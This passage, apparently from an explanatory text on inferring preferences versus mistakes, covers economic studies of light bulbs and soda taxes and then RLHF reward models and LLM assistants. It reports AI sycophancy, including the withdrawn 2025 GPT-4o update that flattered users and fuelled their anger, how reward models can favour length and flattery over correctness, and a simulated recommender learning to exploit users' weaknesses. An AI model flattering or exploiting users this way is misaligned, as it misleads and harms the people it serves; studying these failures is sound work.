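The policy conclusions from the light bulb data can also depend heavily on which remaining preferences an economist accepts. About 23% of informed participants still chose incandescent bulbs at equal prices. Allcott and Taubinsky treated these choices as real preferences. They calculated that a $3 subsidy for fluorescent bulbs would do the most good, and that banning incandescent bulbs would do harm worth 44 cents per package sold, because the people who strongly preferred them would lose more than the misinformed would gain.

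But surprisingly many informed people valued the two packages about equally. The researchers estimated that about 38% of informed participants were clustered there for no obvious reason. If these people had taken a saving of $40 seriously, they would have valued the packages about equally only if their dislike of fluorescent bulbs cancelled it almost exactly.

They may have expected to break the bulbs or throw them away early, in which case they would save little and made no mistake. Or they may have given too little weight to small savings spread over many years, a bias that one screen of information might not remove. To explore the second possibility, the researchers supposed that the fluorescent bulb was really worth $7.66 more to each of them. The ban would then bring a benefit of $1.22 per package. This calculation uses the same choices as the earlier one and changes only the judgement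 about who was mistaken.

### How much soda is too much

*Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019) reviews a harder case. Sugary drinks significantly harm health, and taxes on them are increasingly popular. But people enjoy these drinks, so a tax set as if all consumption were a mistake would take away something they want.

The same researchers tried to separate enjoyment from error in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019). They combined the Nielsen shopping data with a survey that tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked how much they liked various drinks. To measure self-control, the survey asked how strongly they agreed that they had sugary drinks more often than they should.

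The yardstick was a person with the knowledge of a dietitian or nutritionist who did not think she drank too many sugary drinks. The researchers estimated how purchases varied with knowledge and self-control among people with similar incomes, backgrounds and stated liking for them. They then predicted what each household would buy if it matched the yardstick in knowledge and self-control but kept its own tastes. They attributed the predicted purchases to taste and anything above them to error.

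Suppose Omar buys 120 litres of cola a year. He scores 20 points below the average nutritionist on the knowledge test, and each point below that average is associated with 0.6 litres more cola, or 12 litres in total. He also says he drinks somewhat more than he should, and people who say this buy 18 litres more than otherwise similar people who don't. By this method, 30 of Omar's litres are error, and he would buy 90 if he were well informed and had perfect self-control.

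A simple formula turns this excess into a price:

error per litre = excess quantity ÷ fall in quantity for each £1 rise in price

If a rise of 10p per litre makes Omar buy 10 litres less, a rise of £1 would make him buy 100 litres less at the same rate. The error is therefore 30 ÷ 100 = £0.30, or 30p a litre. Raising the price by that much would cut his purchases to 90 litres. If he were half as sensitive to price, the same 30 litres would imply an error of 60p, because it would take twice the price rise to have the same effect.

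The researchers estimated that the average American household would buy 31% to 37% less of sugary drinks if it had a nutritionist's knowledge and perfect self-control. They estimated that the best national tax would be 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce. That range also accounts for health costs that fall on other people and for the tax's effects on rich and poor, so it doesn't measure buyers' mistakes alone.

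Allcott and Taubinsky were able to check the formula in their light bulb experiment, and the result is a reason for caution. Near equal prices, the information raised the fluorescent bulb's share by an average of about 9.5 percentage points, and a $1 price cut raised it by about 10. The formula therefore gives an error of about 94 cents, but the measured change in willingness to pay among people in that price range averaged $2.11.

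The two measures are sure to match only under special conditions, such as when everyone on the verge of switching has made an error of the same size. Suppose everyone who misjudges fluorescent bulbs initially prefers incandescent ones by at least $2. Information could persuade many of them to switch, so the formula would give a large error. A $1 discount on fluorescent bulbs would not be enough to make any of them switch, and would change only the choices of people who had judged the bulbs correctly.

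### A nutritionist who doesn't like cola

The soda method, like the pharmacist comparison, assumes that informed and uninformed people have the same tastes once researchers adjust for the differences they measured. Suppose Hannah, a nutritionist, drinks very little cola because she has never liked sweet drinks. If nutritionists are more likely than other people to share her taste, comparing Omar with them will make some of his ordinary liking for cola look like ignorance.

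If half of the link between knowledge and cola comes from this difference in taste, Omar's ignorance accounts for only 6 of the 12 litres, and the error per litre falls from 30p to 24p. A value learner that used the original estimate would take away 6 litres a year that he wants for good reasons. The problem is worse than with headache pills because the difference in taste makes the estimated mistake too large, whereas doctors' concern for quality would make it too small.

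Asking people how much they like the drinks should help, since the researchers can then compare Hannah with others who like cola as little as she does. But a rating of 3 out of 10 may mean different things to different people. If the ratings measure taste imprecisely, some of the difference in taste will still look like an effect of knowledge.

Adjusting for liking can also remove too much. Perhaps Hannah enjoyed cola until her training made her think of tooth decay whenever she drank it. Her knowledge then reduced her purchases partly by making her like cola less, and researchers who hold liking constant leave out that part of the effect.

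Testing students before and after a nutrition course would help separate these possibilities. If future nutritionists already disliked cola when they enrolled, their training wasn't the reason for the dislike. Giving Omar the relevant facts and recording what he bought afterwards would avoid the comparison with Hannah. The experiment would need to last for months, though, because a single screen of information teaches much less than a nutritionist's training.

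### Choices to set aside

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more general way to judge what is better for a person when her choices conflict. They distinguish the options from conditions that may affect a choice but that an observer considers irrelevant to the options' merits, such as a number the buyer has just seen. By their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

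Ruth, for example, bids £3 for a bar of chocolate after seeing the number 84 and £2 after seeing the number 12. Whichever number she sees, she would buy the bar for less than £2 and refuse to pay more than £3, so the rule gives a clear answer at those prices. At £2.50 her decision depends on the number, so the rule doesn't determine whether she should buy.

To narrow such gaps, an economist can set aside choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. This requires evidence of the misunderstanding apart from the choice itself, such as proof that she had not noticed something or held a false belief. The economist's disapproval of the choice isn't enough. Allcott and Taubinsky apply this rule to light bulbs. They treat the control group's choices as provisionally suspect because those people may not have taken in the energy costs, and they rely on the informed group's choices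 where the two groups differ.

The rule works well for aspirin. If a shopper buys Bayer because she thinks the store-brand tablets contain a different drug, an economist can treat her choice as a mistake. If she knows the drug is the same and still pays $4.30 for the familiar box, her choice counts as a preference.

The informed-buyer yardstick helps less with Ruth, who understands the chocolate equally well whichever number she sees. Evidence that numbers distort bids in general would cast doubt on both of her bids, so an economist would have to ask her again without showing her a number. Treating the number as irrelevant is also a normative assumption, and Victor, who wants to pay more after high numbers, would reject it.

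### Steering without knowing everything

In *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (2018), Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer asked what an observer needs to know before trying to improve someone's choices with nudges, which change how options are presented but not the options themselves. They assumed that the observer starts with a model of how each presentation would affect a person with any given preferences. This assumption is how their approach gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

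The observer then watches what the person chooses under different presentations and rules out preferences that don't fit those choices. One presentation is better than another if it leads to a choice at least as good under every remaining preference. Benkert and Netzer show that the observer can find a better presentation only for some kinds of mistake.

Suppose Leila notices only the two chocolate bars at eye level but always picks the one she likes more. She takes the hazelnut bar when it is beside the plain bar and again beside the dark one. An observer who knows how she chooses can conclude that she likes the hazelnut bar best. He should keep it at eye level, even though he doesn't know which of the other two she prefers.

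Suppose Omar always takes whichever drink is at the front of the fridge. He might prefer water, in which case it would be better to put the water in front, or he might prefer cola. His choices fit both preferences equally well, so observing more of them wouldn't show which one he has.

### Omar at breakfast and at lunch

At breakfast Omar plans to drink water with his lunch, but at lunch he buys a cola, knowing how much sugar it contains. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, list lapses of self-control among the reasons people might harm themselves, alongside limited attention and biased beliefs. On this view, Omar buys the cola by mistake, because his plan at breakfast shows what he wants.

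One could object that this takes one side in a conflict between what Omar plans at breakfast and what he wants at lunch. At breakfast he isn't thirsty, so planning to give up a cola takes no sacrifice. At lunch he could say the plan gave too much weight to his health and too little to one of the few pleasures of his working day. Neither opinion depends on a false belief about the drink.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't resolve the conflict. Omar sometimes chooses water over cola and sometimes the reverse, so neither is clearly better for him. Nobody has shown that he misunderstood anything either time, so there is no reason to set either choice aside.

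The best argument for calling the cola a mistake is that Omar says he drinks more than he should. He may mean that he wishes he drank less, but he may also be repeating what his doctor says, with no real wish to change. Similarly, someone who says he should call his mother more often isn't necessarily making a mistake each time he doesn't call.

Omar's actions are better evidence. If he pays extra for small cans or asks his wife not to keep cola in the house, he cares enough about the plan to give something up for it. Even this isn't conclusive, because he may do these things only when he isn't thirsty, and they would then show what he wants at breakfast rather than at lunchtime.

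His agreement with the plan would be more convincing if he gave it while he wanted the cola. A value learner could ask him at lunch, before he opens the can, whether he would like help drinking less. If he says yes both then and at breakfast, he has the same goal at both times, and it seems fair to treat the cola as a lapse. If he defends the cola at lunch, his views at the two times conflict, and the learner should not record that conflict as an error.

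In that case, only the 12 litres due to his lack of knowledge would still count as excess, or fewer if nutritionists like Hannah simply dislike cola. The error would fall from 30p a litre to 12p at most. The learner could tell him what he doesn't know about sugar, offer him a weekly limit, and let him choose the rules for lifting it. If he turned down the limit, it should keep ordering the cola.

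## Ratings of chatbot answers: length, flattery and what the model learns

A value learner can collect Omar's answers about cola at breakfast and again at lunch, but a company that trains a chatbot often gets only one judgement of an answer, from someone who has just read it. Companies collect many such judgements because they can't always define a good answer in advance. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Unlike a question about who is president, the poems have no right answer, so a company can only ask people which they like better.

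Engineers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on that model.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to produce a single number, the reward, for each answer. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the most common kind assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If answer A's reward exceeds answer B's by *d*, then

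P(rater chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

Engineers fit the model to a large set of comparisons. For each comparison, they calculate a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if P was 88% and about 2.13 if P was 12%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so a high reward means only that raters would choose the answer over others, and the answer may still be bad.

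The formula assumes a planner under which the rater usually chooses what she wants more and otherwise errs at random. It doesn't allow for bias, so anything that consistently attracts raters raises the reward, whether or not they would defend choosing it.

### How length earns a reward

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 88% of the time, and a long answer over an equally correct short one just as often. The fitted model then gives 2 points for being correct and 2 for being long, so a long wrong answer ties with a short correct one. If raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 73% of the time, flattery adds another point. Assuming the effects add up, the model predicts that raters will choose a long, wrong, flattering answer over a short, correct, plain one 73% of the time. Swapping the labels "correct" and "long" would not change any of these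 numbers.

Errors are often harder to notice than length, which makes the problem worse. Suppose only one rater in ten can tell which answer is wrong, and the others guess. The correct answer then wins 55% of the time, which is worth about 0.2 points. If eight raters in ten slightly prefer the longer answer, length is worth about 1.4 points, or seven times as much. The formula measures how reliably raters choose something, so length can score higher than correctness even if every rater thinks a factual error matters far more than an extra paragraph.

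A chatbot trained on these rewards can score higher by writing longer answers than by getting more facts right. Lambert's *Preference Data* calls such data a proxy, which engineers use because they can't specify exactly what people want.

### An update that pleased its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

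In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. The company released the update anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the existing one.

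OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks just after reading an answer, much as Omar's purchase at lunch records what he wants when he is thirsty.

The episode shows that a company may withdraw a version that did well in user tests. It is weaker evidence about flattery itself, because the explanation comes from the company and the risks it lists, such as emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, are concerns rather than measured effects. Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect measure. A user whose chatbot praises her weak business plan may stay satisfied for months, until she struggles to find customers.

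### Length, lists and praise

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to melt chocolate and gives a longer answer a higher rating. The longer answer may warn her that a few drops of water can ruin the chocolate, in which case her rating reflects better content and length is a sign of quality. If the extra sentences only repeat the instructions, but she assumes that a long answer must be thorough, she makes the same kind of error as Clara, who inferred quality from a grand label. Or she may enjoy reading about chocolate, which is a taste.

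To test whether people who rate longer answers higher prefer the detail or are making a mistake, a company could give them the same facts about melting chocolate at two lengths and ask for a rating after they have melted it. This would also make raters more like users. A rater at a desk has time to read both answers, while a cook has a pan on the stove, so the rater may have a genuine and well-informed preference for detail that the cook doesn't share.

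The value of formatting depends even more on the task. A numbered list helps with a recipe but would be odd in a letter of condolence. A reward model that gave lists the same bonus everywhere would wrongly apply a sensible preference about recipes to letters. Lambert also notes that how options are displayed on screen influences which one people prefer. If a list wins only because it looks neat beside a block of text, its advantage should shrink when people see each answer alone.

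Nadia may want a chatbot to be polite for the same reasons she prefers a polite seller, and if so, a higher rating for courtesy shows a preference. But flattery such as "your plan is brilliant" makes a claim about the plan. It pleases her largely because she believes it, and she would probably value it less if she learned that the chatbot said the same to everyone. By the standard of informed preference, the higher rating she gives it is mostly a mistake. She might still want encouragement that she knows is generous, perhaps the night before a marathon, and she can ask for it.

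An assistant that spends her money should be especially careful about learning from her approval at the moment of purchase, because it might learn to praise every choice she was about to make, including the expensive ones. Asking her a month later whether she was glad she bought something would give it better evidence.

### What raters think the machine can do

A rating can also depend on what the rater believes about the system she is training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched 15 pairs of videos and said which driving they preferred. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

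One group first watched a video of the car overtaking safely and obeying traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we paired a random person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for caution in about two-thirds of pairs, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs can change ratings, but not which video changed them or what people assume without seeing a video.

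Preferring a slower, safer route to a fast one along a cliff is reasonable if the car tends to slip. The preference is mistaken when it rests on a false belief about the car. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent crossing a grid that had a cliff on one side. When the agent never slipped, raters who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.92, while raters who thought it moved at random half the time trained it to 3.47. When it did move at random half the time, the correct belief again gave the better result, −7.36 against −8.45. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never slipped did better than those who knew the truth.

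Suppose a user tells a new shopping assistant to buy only refundable train tickets. She may like being able to change her plans, or she may expect the assistant to book the wrong day. If the assistant records a lasting preference for refundable tickets, it will keep paying extra for them even after it has become reliable. It should ask for her reason, and ask again after she has seen it book tickets correctly.

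The wording of the question also affects ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short routes through a simple driving game, where one route may collect more points while the other shows better decisions. They shifted people's answers by training them to judge in a particular way, and sometimes just by changing the question, without trying to change what people wanted from the game. They argue that ratings are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. They also cite studies in which people who knew they were training a system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

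A shopping assistant faces the same ambiguity. Suppose it buys a customer a cheap ticket that can't be refunded, and the trip goes ahead as planned. The customer could reasonably give different answers to "Are you happy with the ticket?", which is about the result, and "Did I choose well?", which is about the decision.

### The value or the wrapper

Even a sincere choice may not show which feature of the chosen option the person preferred. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models resolve this ambiguity. It combined 11 values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm, with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address.

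A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For example, the user always picks a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that puts justice first. The model then predicts the user's choice with the surface features swapped, between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that puts justice first. Its score is the proportion of tests in which its prediction follows the value. Guessing would give 0.5.

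The nine models scored 0.30 on average, so they followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step and telling them to follow the deeper value.

| Model | Ordinary question | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
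| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reasoning lowered the scores, perhaps because the models' written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Models followed the value of tradition in 51% of tests and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in 42%.

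Showing the models 40 examples instead of five did not help, since every example fits both explanations. For the same reason, the test has no certain right answer, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. In a separate check, people predicted the user's choice from her values 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what she valued. The models also did well when told her values, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

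The low scores are worrying because people have deep values as well as shallow preferences, but they would be more worrying if shallow preferences weren't real. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw this distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of desire. A deep value is something people want to want when they reflect, such as loyalty. A shallow preference is something they simply want, such as one accent over another, without necessarily endorsing that want.

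By this definition Leila's liking for hazelnuts is shallow but genuine, since she has no wish to be rid of it. Calling a preference shallow means that it matters little to someone's idea of who she is, not that she has made an error. The categories can also overlap in one person. Someone may want formal address because she thinks it shows respect, and someone else may prefer an accent because she is hard of hearing and understands it better.

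A shopping assistant should follow the preference that matters more to the user when no product satisfies both. Suppose a user has always bought Fair Trade chocolate in plain paper. One day the shop has only a Fair Trade bar in shiny foil and an ordinary bar in plain paper. An assistant that behaved like the tested models would buy the ordinary bar about seven times in ten. Her other purchases might show which preference matters more to her, for example if she buys Fair Trade coffee in a shiny tin. If they don't, the assistant should ask her, because it could otherwise keep buying the wrong bar for years.

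### What a model would pay for a view

When an assistant chooses between products, its choices imply prices for their features, even if nobody has specified any. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) worked out these prices for hotel rooms. The researchers told each model that it made all of a user's decisions, then gave it 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six other features.

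They analysed the choices with essentially the same formula that reward models use. Each feature raises or lowers a room's score, and the difference in scores determines the chance that the model picks one room over the other. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of one dollar gives the implied willingness to pay. If a harbour view raises the score by 0.6 and each extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

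The last column of the table gives estimates for people, taken from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues that used the same room features. All figures are in Hong Kong dollars.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
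| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models' choices implied a lower value for the view than people's choices did, and a far higher value for free cancellation. Llama's choices implied that a refundable room was worth HK$1,200 extra. If an assistant paid that much for a user who valued the option at HK$122, the user would lose over HK$1,000. Reusens and colleagues do not treat the human figures as correct answers, and an average is weak evidence of what a particular guest wants. But an assistant that knows nothing about its user would need a reason to depart so far from what people usually pay.

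The description of the hotel club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers left those details out, the price implied by Llama's choices fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They warn that hotels could exploit this by describing a feature at length. That is plausible, but the cut also removed facts about what the club offered, and a sensible guest would pay less for a club she knew nothing about. Padding the description with words that added no facts would better test whether length alone raises the price.

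Information about the user had a much larger effect. When the models were shown three past choices of the more expensive room, their implied price for the club was 6 to 10 times as high. When the researchers said that the user was on a business trip and her company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied price rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The room's price had almost no influence on Gemini's choice, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero and gave a huge result that isn't a realistic bid. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so the researchers could not calculate a price.

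Real people's habits are less extreme. A student might pay a little more to be able to cancel, and a company might object to paying double for cocktails. Three expensive stays might also date from a job with a generous travel budget, in which case they reflect her employer's money rather than her tastes. An assistant should know who is paying, and it needs a spending limit that it can't override based on the preferences it infers. It can ask her how much she values any feature that would add much to the bill.

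### A typical American's preferences

Language models might still contain a good deal of information about what people value in general, since they are trained on so much human writing. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described a person's work, family and friendships, and varied in things such as income and age at death.

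Two people who saw the same pair of answers agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, with a correlation of 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people behaved as though they were choosing at random in about 30% of cases, compared with less than 10% for the model. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

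The model also came fairly close on how much income people would give up for a longer life or less hardship at work. When it answered directly, its valuations were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, they differed by 50% to 150%, even though it predicted people's choices better.

Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers people's preferences or copies their biases. It doesn't copy every bias, though. In their study, people's choices depended slightly on which story came first, although the order has nothing to do with which life is better. The model's direct answers shifted in the opposite direction, and about five times as strongly. A designer could reduce the model's bias by showing it each pair in both orders. A bias that runs through most human writing would be much harder to detect, because the model's answers would match people's.

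The bigger limitation is that an assistant works for one person, who may not share the majority's preference. On average, about 20% of people truly preferred the life that the majority rejected, and an assistant that predicted the majority's view perfectly would still be wrong about them. Giving the model a respondent's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about her attitudes did not noticeably improve the results. The typical preference is a reasonable first guess when a user has said nothing, but her own choices and instructions should soon replace it.

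### Serving likes or exploiting weaknesses

An assistant that learns someone's biases along with her tastes can use that knowledge to correct her mistakes or to profit from them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the danger with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 options.

Each video has five features that a user may like, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers. Let *L* be the squared distance between the video and her likes, and *W* the squared distance between the video and her weaknesses. Smaller distances mean a closer match. The chance that she watches to the end is

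P(watches) = e^(−*L* − *W*)

The video is worth 10 − 100*L* to her, and doing something else is worth zero. Her weaknesses affect whether she watches but not what she gets out of it.

Suppose one video closely matches her tastes but has few tricks, with *L* = 0.05 and *W* = 0.7. She has a 47% chance of watching it, and it is worth 5 to her. A second video is full of tricks and matches her tastes less well, with *L* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.1. She has a 78% chance of watching it, and it is worth −5 to her. A service that recommends the video she is more likely to watch will choose the second, which leaves her worse off.

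Gorman and Armstrong found the same pattern across 150 simulated users. One system knew users' likes and weaknesses and chose whatever they were most likely to watch. Users watched its videos about 77% of the time and ended up at about −2.4. With a system that chose the video they would like most, users watched 46% of the time and ended up at about +3.

A system designed only to get videos watched, which began with no information about the user, gradually came to behave like the one that had complete information about her. So did a system that began with only her likes. This second system served her better at first, then worse as it learned her weaknesses from what she watched. Leaving her weaknesses out of the initial data would therefore protect her only for a while, because the harm comes from the system's objective.

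A shopping assistant that earned a commission on each sale would have a similar incentive. If it learned that Ruth bids more after seeing a high number, it could show her a £30 bar just before the £3 one. An assistant designed to serve her could use the same knowledge to hide the £30 bar until she had said what she would pay.

The simulation starts with each feature already classified as a like or a weakness, which skips the hardest part of the problem. A real system would have only the record that Leila finishes videos with cliffhangers. She might feel trapped by them or she might love suspense, and the system couldn't tell which without outside information, such as labelled examples. If she loves suspense, a system that treats cliffhangers as a weakness will recommend duller videos to correct a problem she doesn't have.
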